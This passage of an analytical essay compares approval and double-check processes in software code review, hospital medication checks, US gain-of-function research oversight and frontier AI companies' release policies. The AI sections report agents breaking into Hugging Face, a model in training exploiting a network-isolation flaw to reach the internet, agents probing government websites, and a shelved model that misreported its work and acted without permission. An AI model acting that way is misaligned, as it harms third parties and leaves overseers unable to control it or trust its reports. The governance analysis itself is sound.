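| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

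These percentages understate how much work people were still doing. Because volume had tripled, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

Late in the period, the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. This exempted them from human approval, and the records show the exemption. Human approvals without comments are harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

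### Why a flat revert rate proves little

He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent, so the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9 to 15 per cent. Reviewers may have become stricter, or developers may have abandoned more of their AI-written attempts. The merge rate is also a poor measure of quality because lenient reviewing would raise it.

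Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative because they happen after approval. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. But the revert rate depends on how many faulty changes developers submit, how many reviewers miss, and how many of the missed ones somebody later notices and undoes. The invented figures below show how very different reviews can produce the same rate.

| Situation | Faulty changes submitted | Missed in review | Missed faults later reverted | Reverts |
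|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 4% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Shallow review of better code | 2.5% | 80% | 50% | 1% |
| Shallow review, and fewer people notice faults | 4% | 80% | 31% | 1% |

In the second case, the company could review less and ship equally sound code. In the third, 3.2 per cent of all submitted changes are faulty and get past review, compared with 2 per cent under careful review. Developers might notice fewer faults because they no longer know the code well. The study's measures also miss faults that cause trouble much later. The researchers see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that they cannot rule out some harm.

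When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the end. Reviewers evidently scrutinised at least some of the AI-written code. But the extra time may include waiting as well as reading, and the company chose which pull requests to label.

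The pattern for individual reviewers is more worrying. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. It looks as though reviewers had a fixed amount of careful attention and approved most of the additional work without commenting.

The slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge. Overall times had improved by then because more changes were bypassing this kind of review, so a manager who watched only the average might have thought the reviewers had caught up.

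Automated review could still make up for some of the lost human attention because it can read every change and does not get tired. But a model that reviews code may share blind spots with the model that wrote it, particularly if the two are closely related. The company could test for this by planting faults in a sample of changes and comparing how many the human and automated reviewers catch, which a count of automated reviews would not show.

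### How a check becomes a signature

The simplest explanation is that each person relies on the other. The two-signer calculation for approval gates showed that a second signature adds little when the second signer mostly copies the first. Rank can make this worse, since a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Nurses may also miss an error even when they check the right step. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors occurred before the nurses’ double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step together without noticing the error.

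Workload makes reliance tempting. Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, time pressure, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free second nurse among the reasons that nurses skip checks. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) describes children's wards in England where the medicine rooms were too small for the staff who needed them. Staff prepared most doses at the nurses' station instead, amid alarms, doorbells and questions from parents. These conditions make it very hard for two nurses to work separately, even when policy requires it.

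The rarity of faults probably also makes checkers less attentive. If one dose in 1,000 contained a serious error, a nurse who checked 20 doses a shift would encounter one about every 50 shifts. On the other shifts, a careless check would turn out as well as a careful one, much as each safe shuttle flight seemed to confirm that damaged O-rings were acceptable.

But the rarity of errors cannot explain the Sydney results, because about 40 per cent of the doses that required a double-check had at least one error. The researchers counted as an error any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy on giving medicines, except wrong timing. Some of these departures may have been ordinary habits on the ward, which a second nurse would have no reason to question.

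None of this appears in written records. Zhao and colleagues note that studies often measure compliance by whether someone documented a second check, which doesn't show whether the check was independent. Staff may also disagree about what the signature means. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* describes an English hospital trust where policy intended the second signature to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. The nurses and the policy's writers could both look at a signed form and believe the nurses had followed the rule, even if the second nurse had checked only the bag or syringe.

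### Dropping checks that add little

Westbrook wants hospitals to let nurses decide when they need a double-check instead of always requiring one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, researchers found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. The result is encouraging, but one unit is a small sample for detecting a change in rare and serious errors.

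The time spent on checking is easier to measure. In Sydney, each double-check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checks and 2.98 without. At that rate, hospitals prevent one error for about every 1,160 checks, which take roughly 124 hours of nursing time at Sydney's pace. That time may be worth spending to prevent a fatal dose of chemotherapy, but not to prevent a small mistake with a vitamin.

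This favours fewer checks, reserved for the most dangerous medicines, with enough time and staff to do them independently. Zhao and colleagues recommend much the same. A hospital would also decide openly which doses need only one nurse, instead of leaving busy staff to decide how much of the second check to skip. Researchers in Britain have planned a feasibility study, *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026), of withdrawing unnecessary double-checks.

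He and his colleagues similarly advise software companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more.

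## Government review of dangerous pathogen research

The US government also requires a second review of some pathogen research before funding it. But under its 2017 rules, the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether the project needed that review. The panel has reviewed four projects since then.

Research that makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease is often called gain-of-function research. It is usually done to learn how a pandemic might start and how to prepare for one. After disputed bird flu experiments and safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for some of this research in October 2014. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 21 projects that included experiments subject to the pause, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors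 at GAO. In January 2017 the White House told departments what kind of review they needed before funding could resume. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, set up its review that December.

### From application to funding decision

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic* (2017) covers "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent, and that are likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. A proposal goes through these steps:

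1. An investigator applies for a grant, and expert reviewers judge the proposal's scientific merit.
2. The funding agency decides whether the work is "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen.
3. If it is, the agency must refer the proposal to an HHS panel, with an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks.
4. The panel applies eight criteria, such as whether the benefits justify the risks and whether a safer method would work as well. If the proposal fails any of them, the panel recommends against funding.
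5. The funding agency makes the final decision and reports it to HHS and the White House science office.

The panel belongs to a single department, though officials from other departments can attend but not vote. The agency must ask for the panel's advice, but it can fund a project against that advice.

All four referrals came from one part of NIH, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Its staff screen applications and send possible cases to a committee of NIAID staff and leaders, which considers whether the panel should see them.

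### What the panel decided

The current official count is in ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from the HHS agency that coordinates the panel.

| Year of referral | Panel's view of the enhanced-pathogen work | What NIAID did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (two projects) | Acceptable with changes | Funded both and made the changes a condition |
| 2019 | Not acceptable as proposed | Left out that work, and NIH funded the rest |
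| 2024 | Not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of the project |

HHS now reports that the panel turned down the enhanced-pathogen work in the 2019 project, but an earlier version of its page described some of that work as acceptable. GAO also reported that the panel had accepted the project with extra safeguards, and that NIH then funded a revised version using other methods. The two accounts may partly agree, since a project can be unacceptable as proposed but acceptable with more safeguards. They still differ on who stopped the enhanced-pathogen work, because in the earlier account NIH chose to drop it.

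The panel's review was evidently more than a formality for the projects that reached it. The panel approved none of the four projects as submitted, and GAO found that the conditions on the two funded projects matched the panel's recommendations.

### Why there were only four

One reason so few projects have been reviewed is that the 2017 framework's definition leaves out pathogens found in nature, as well as surveillance and vaccine development, even if that work modifies a pathogen. The framework also requires a likely threat to people, while the 2014 pause covered work expected to make certain viruses more dangerous in mammals. NIH had found 21 projects subject to the pause, but HHS identifies only two of the four reviewed projects as having been subject to it. Some of the others may have fallen outside the new definition, and some may have ended or changed during the three-year pause.

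HHS may also have little research of this kind to review. Two other HHS agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration, told GAO that they had not funded any. The framework does not apply to privately funded research, and White House officials could not tell GAO how much of it there was.

Some scientists may have avoided government review by withdrawing proposals for dangerous pathogen research or never submitting them. The Congressional Research Service (2022) found no public data on how many projects, if any, had been referred for review and then withdrawn. Such data would not include scientists who never applied.

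The last explanation is that funding agencies did not refer some proposals to the panel, which can review only what they send it. HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated", and one expert told GAO that some people might read it as more likely than not, and others as certain. Suppose an agency receives 20 proposals, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of creating an enhanced pathogen. Under the "more likely than not" reading, the agency would refer none of them, even though the chance that at least one creates such a pathogen is 88 per cent.

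NIH officials told GAO that the criteria were clear. But NIAID had told its staff, in its own written guidance, to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding which proposals to send to its internal committee. GAO took this as a sign that the framework needed to be clearer.

The count of four cannot show how much each explanation contributed. To show that, HHS would need to publish how many proposals NIAID considered but decided not to refer, and why.

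### The EcoHealth Alliance grants

EcoHealth Alliance is a New York nonprofit that studies how diseases pass from wildlife to people. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) is an audit of three NIH grants to EcoHealth, worth about $8 million in total. EcoHealth passed part of the first grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH did not refer any of the three grants to the panel.

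The first grant began in 2014. Two years later NIAID warned EcoHealth that its work on bat coronaviruses might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the work was very unlikely to produce a dangerous virus, and it offered to stop and tell NIAID if a virus grew faster than a set benchmark. NIAID decided that the pause did not apply and made the offer a condition of the grant. In 2018 NIAID checked the grant against the new framework and decided that it did not need to refer the work to the review panel. It kept a similar condition and added that fast growth might lead to such a review.

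NIH officials gave GAO two reasons for not referring the grant. The bat viruses had not been shown to infect people, so they did not count as potential pandemic pathogens. NIH also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people.

Under this condition, the panel would become involved only after an experiment had produced a worrying result, and only if EcoHealth reported it. EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year was due in September 2019. NIH should have sent a reminder within 30 days, but the inspector general found no sign that it did so until July 2021. EcoHealth submitted the report that August, nearly two years late.

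When NIH read the report, it concluded that a virus had passed the benchmark and that EcoHealth should have said so immediately. EcoHealth disputed that the experiment showed enhanced growth. It also said that it had described the experiment in its fourth-year report, but NIH could not confirm that it was the same one. The inspector general agreed with NIH that a progress report is not immediate notice, but also faulted NIH for not clearly explaining how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should give notice.

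The second grant, from 2020, better supports the critics' case. NIAID staff noticed a reference to possible enhanced pathogens and asked EcoHealth for details. A week after noticing it, they decided that the work was outside the framework, without sending it to the internal committee. They noted that the decision could change and added another stop-work condition. Bypassing the committee is hard to reconcile with an instruction to err on the side of inclusion, although the staff did ask questions first. For the third grant, NIAID said the application had enough information to rule out a referral, but it gave the auditors no further record of having considered one.

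The inspector general concluded that NIH had missed opportunities to monitor the research more effectively. The auditors did not decide whether NIH should have referred the grants, which was a scientific question outside their expertise. They recommended that NIH check whether NIAID staff were following their own guidance, and NIH generally agreed with the audit's recommendations. A letter from the Office of Senator Rick Scott goes further, using the same guidance to criticise the lack of a panel review. The panel did not exist when the first grant began, but NIAID could have referred that grant to it in 2018.

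The auditors' evidence concerns late reports, missing records and decisions about referral. Those failures would matter whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory or in nature, and the evidence does not show which. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe the experiments in either progress report were associated with the virus that causes COVID-19. The auditors did not test that claim or assess any experimental results.

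### From a review to a ban

In December 2022 Congress required a policy with a clear scope and consistent procedures for referring research (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*). The following month GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated", but HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

Meanwhile, a federal advisory board of outside experts had been evaluating the framework at the government's request. Its report, NSABB (2023), also covered a separate policy on research that others could misuse. According to PharmaNewsIntel, the board's draft recommendations included amending the framework to require wider federal review.

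The government issued a policy in 2024 that combined oversight of both kinds of research. It was due to start in May 2025, and the 2017 framework applied in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. The government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, in July 2026.

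| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who first identifies the research | The funding agency | The investigator, in a written statement that the institution certifies |
| Most dangerous research | Eligible for funding after review | No federal funding |
| Borderline research | No separate category | Eligible if a review finds that it is outside the ban |
| Reviewer | An HHS panel whose members are not public | One government-wide body that must name its members |
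| Final funding decision | The funding agency | The funding agency |
| Check on non-referral | None specified | The review body may audit up to 25 per cent of statements that research is outside the policy |

The new policy also addresses GAO's complaint about vague wording. Under the policy, research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they are not confident it will happen. In the example of 20 proposals, a 10 per cent chance would probably be enough to require a review.

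The policy has no waiver for banned research. In a declared health emergency, or for research critical to national security, officials can only request a faster review, within 30 days instead of the usual 90. It may be easier to avoid the ban by redefining the research. The ban covers research that could have "significant negative societal consequences", and under a footnote, reviewers should weigh medical benefits against those consequences. A funder that expected a project to produce a valuable vaccine could therefore argue that the ban did not cover it.

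Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place.

### Broad review or independent review

Many researchers say the new policy covers too much. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would impede the response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit research that could help prevent or treat disease. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar concerns among biosafety experts.

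Delay is a drawback of strict oversight. The two projects that the panel accepted had passed scientific review in 2013, but NIAID did not release money for the disputed experiments until 2019. Most of that delay came from the pause, and the panel's review accounted for a small part. In another example, CDC officials told GAO that they kept the COVID-19 virus off a list of tightly regulated pathogens because laboratories would have had to report every patient sample that contained it. The law allowed emergency exemptions, but only for 60 days.

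One objection to narrow review criteria applied by the funder is that they can miss the research they exist to catch. An agency that has found a project scientifically worthwhile has a reason to conclude that the project needs no further review. In the US Senate, any opponent of a bill can raise a point of order, but the 2017 framework let nobody outside the funding agency send a project to the review panel.

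The 2026 policy only partly fixes this. Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and notes that it puts responsibility squarely on the investigator, who also wants the project to go ahead. Funding agencies must check investigators' statements, but they also set up the review body and can reject its advice.

Audits and penalties are therefore the main new protection against non-referral. An investigator or institution that makes a false statement can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. If the review body audits a random 25 per cent of statements each year, an investigator who makes one false statement a year has a 76 per cent chance of having at least one of them audited within five years. But 25 per cent is the maximum, and if the body audits only 2 per cent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

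Researchers mostly object that the rules are too broad, while critics of the old system object to who applies them. Narrowing the definition of covered research and making referral decisions more independent could address both objections. The new review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, but the policy does not require agencies to publish how many proposals they decided not to refer to it.

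## Release approvals inside AI companies

US rules on pathogen research let the agency that wanted to fund a project decide whether the project needed a second review. Companies that build advanced AI have even more control over their own approvals, because they write the rules, test the model, judge the results and decide whether to release the model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have each published a policy for their frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The policies list capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards on models that have them.

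### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out these steps:

1. Staff test the model in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A "High" model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a "Critical" one could create a new kind of risk.
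3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision.
5. The board of directors can reverse it.

OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a release. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", and leadership can decide without it. The group has the final say only on whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear.

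According to OpenAI (2025), a Safety and Security Committee of its board oversees major releases. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left that committee in 2024. Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* describes the same basic division of power in the first version of the framework, from December 2023.

The group advises and the leadership decides on changes to the framework, just as they do on releases. In Barbera and Jackson's terms, the ordinary threshold and the rule-change threshold are the same. A chief executive who wants to release a model that the framework forbids can therefore change the framework first. Only the board can stop this. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, but he was back within days and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. Directors may hesitate to overrule a chief executive if they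 expect to lose their seats for it.

The process has since become harder to follow. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automatically generated database entry, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which does not promise a review of every release. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has its own sections on responsibility for risk and on approving changes.

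Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and had updated it as recently as May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Under the version before February 2026, a Responsible Scaling Officer ran the process and made the final decisions together with the chief executive. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

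Anthropic's current policy requires more approval when the company justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what other companies are already causing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that both the board and the trust must approve in that case. Approval rules seldom make an exception harder to get than an ordinary approval. In Washington State, for example, suspending the tax rule took fewer votes than raising taxes under it. However, a critic commenting on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

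A Launch Review forum approves model releases at Google DeepMind, according to Google (2026). Senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sit on a council that considers advanced AI. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a requirement for models with dangerous capabilities. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, staff must argue that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve the argument before general release.

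Google's 2025 wording did not specify which body would approve a release. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a list of three internal councils joined by "and/or", so managers could apparently choose among them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the 2026 version, calls the framework's new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

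### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft once had something closer to a two-key rule, with a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed AI systems before release. In a policy statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described the board as approving either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain capability. By that description, neither company could release such a model alone.

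Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, through its Bing search engine, without the safety board's approval. He had heard this from others. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged to the newspaper that Bing had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

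The New Yorker returned to the test in April 2026, in an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that the magazine found OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Bing users in India did not know they were trying an unreleased model.

It is less clear what OpenAI's directors knew. In her 2025 book about Altman, *The Optimist*, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that the directors learned of the test from an employee, after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* repeats the claim that Altman did not mention the test and notes that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Microsoft's admission is the best evidence in the affair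 because the company had nothing to gain from it. The admission establishes that nobody sent the test to the safety board, but not who inside OpenAI kept quiet about it.

The approval process failed because the test was never submitted for approval. Microsoft already had a working copy of the model, so it could run the test without anything further from OpenAI. A missile operator, by contrast, cannot launch alone because the second key slot is out of reach. An agreement between two companies is a weak safeguard if either can act without the other and explain afterward.

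The second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 from 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the safety board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice. The directors reportedly received this account in material compiled by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who wanted Altman removed, so it is not neutral. It also does not establish whether the rules required a review. OpenAI has answered the wider criticism with a law firm's report from March 2024, which attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

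### Which models need a review

The GPT-4 Turbo dispute could arise because the safety board reviewed only models above a certain capability, and somebody had to decide whether a variant of an approved model needed review. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly covers a release only if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing report addresses the risk. A smaller model derived from one that stayed below the High threshold normally needs no further measures.

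Some limit of this kind makes sense, because advisers who had to study every small update would have less time for the dangerous ones. But it also lets the company answer almost any complaint about a missing review. When security researchers raised concerns about GPT-4.1 in 2025, OpenAI pointed to the framework's definition of what it covers, CyberScoop reported. The company also cited a 2023 promise to prioritize testing models more powerful than the industry's best.

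Even a model that clearly needs a review may get a hurried one. In 2024 OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o before its safety team had begun testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. The team had less than a week to test the model. A spokesman said that the launch had been stressful but that the company had not cut corners. Both statements may be true, but a reviewer who finds a serious fault after the invitations have gone out has to ask the company to cancel the party as well as delay the model.

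### If a rival releases first

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

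The reasoning behind the clause is that strict safeguards prevent little harm if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. How far that is true depends on whether the two companies' safeguards fail in the same cases. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 per cent of attempts at misuse and the rival's block 80 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 85 per cent and still block more than the rival. If the two companies' failures are unrelated, an attacker who tries both models would then succeed 32 per cent of the time instead of 21 per cent. But if every attempt that gets past OpenAI's safeguards would also get past the rival's, the attacker succeeds 20 per cent of the time either way.

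The first condition should therefore rule out many uses of the clause, but OpenAI would make the estimate itself. The third condition is weaker than it looks, because "more protective" only requires safeguards stronger than those of the least careful serious competitor. If that competitor loosens its safeguards again, the minimum required of OpenAI also falls.

The duty to announce is the best part of the clause because it makes public a decision that might otherwise have been made quietly. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. However, a rival's release can also influence an approval without any announcement, because the advisory group ordinarily considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If the group judged a model acceptable because similar ones were already on the market, it would be following the normal procedure, and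 the framework would not require a separate notice.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a stricter promise. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. Even before the rewrite, though, if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could reduce the risk by other means until they were.

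In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its old policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic changed the rule openly rather than waiving it. It now promises detailed Risk Reports that explain why it is going ahead and assess both the overall risk and the risk it adds. GovAI points out that Anthropic can use these reports to warn that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even as it carries on.

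Anthropic's main reason was that if one company paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". The company also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it could not achieve the strongest security without government help.

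Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worried in the same Time article about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed point at which work must stop, the danger can increase gradually and no single step will set off an alarm. A second objection is that Anthropic removed the pledge to pause for the situation in which it would have mattered most. Such a pledge is useful only when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and the main reason is that it would lose ground to competitors. Dal Bó's theory of supermajorities starts from this problem, which is known as time inconsistency.

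Anthropic's argument about competitors is still serious. If its models are safer than average, a long pause could leave users with less safe ones. But the new condition would not work well as a general rule. If every company pauses only when it has a significant lead, at most one company has to pause, and in a close race none does.

### The decisions to stop in 2026

Although neither company had a firm rule that forced it to stop, both slowed down within the year.

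| Decision | What came before it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and pauses other training | OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July | Run held until 28 August; other training paused for two weeks |
| September: OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models | A model in training got limited internet access on 20 September | 11 days |
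| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests | Not released in October as planned |
| Autumn: Anthropic delays the first stage of training for new frontier models | No safety incident, according to the company | Six weeks |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding it for success. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models.

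The August pause followed directly from the break-in. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI links the pause to work on tighter containment and a new version of the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The pause therefore began with an outsider's discovery, and it is hard to credit the approval process with it.

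A written rule may have helped. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, rated Astra as Critical and described the stronger safeguards it required. The company began releasing the model two days later.

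Under the halt rule, OpenAI decides which safeguards are good enough to end a halt. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still preparing the new version on 18 August 2026, two weeks before it gave Astra that rating. By November it was releasing a Critical model made for finding and exploiting security flaws, though only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. This complies with the rule if the safeguards are adequate. But a rating that called for a halt in April 2025, when no safeguards for it existed, did not prevent a restricted release 19 months later.

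The September pause also followed an incident. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training exploited a flaw in its network isolation, and that OpenAI then stopped work on its strongest models for 11 days. An Associated Press report instead connects the pause to earlier incidents, over the summer, in which agents probed US government websites. The explanations are compatible, since a new escape would look much more serious after the earlier incidents.

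### Refusing to release GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that an internal approval at an AI company can depend on test results. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but cancelled the release because of concerns. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at long tasks without human help, but less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

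*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described a trade-off between making a model less lazy and keeping it within its limits, because a model that keeps asking for permission can seem lazy. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but worse at staying within its limits. The news came out one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company has often presented new products.

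Internal tests were the immediate cause of the decision, since no incident involving users of GPT-6.1 Astra had forced it. Outside pressure probably raised the standard. OpenAI had been under scrutiny since July, and earlier in September Altman had publicly backed a slower pace of development. A release that went wrong after that would have been very hard to defend. Refusing was also easier because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, two smaller models had come out the week before and more were on the way, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. NASA also had an alternative in the Starliner case, because another capsule could bring the astronauts home.

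The public accounts attribute the decision to "OpenAI". They do not give the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, or whether Altman followed it or decided before receiving it. The shelving is therefore good evidence that someone with authority took the tests seriously, but weak evidence about the approval process.

Anthropic's six-week training delay is even harder to explain. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the company's statement that it made the decision independently of any safety incidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then been calling for the whole industry to slow down, so the delay may have been partly meant as an example. Anthropic delayed training in the same year that it dropped its pledge to pause, which suggests that the written pledge did not determine whether the company would slow down.

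### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, as news of the shelved model came out, OpenAI proposed a new approval gate. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

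The proposal adds a gate that was missing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a rule about releases could not have stopped them. The 2025 framework requires safeguards during development mainly for models at the Critical level, though it also requires security controls and some limits on internal use at the High level. The new requirement would apply to every frontier run of this kind, whatever level the company thinks the model has reached.

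A safety case also reverses the burden of proof that NASA's managers placed on engineers during Columbia's last flight. The people who want to continue must show that continuing is safe. If they cannot tell whether a model is hiding something, that counts against the run.

The main weaknesses concern who judges the case. Its writers want the run to continue, so they may leave out evidence that doesn't support it. Someone needs the power to reject the case, and under the 2025 framework that would again be the chief executive. Stopping a run that has already started is also expensive, because the computers sit idle or staff have to find other uses for them. Decision-makers will therefore face stronger pressure to waive a gate in the middle of training than one at the beginning.

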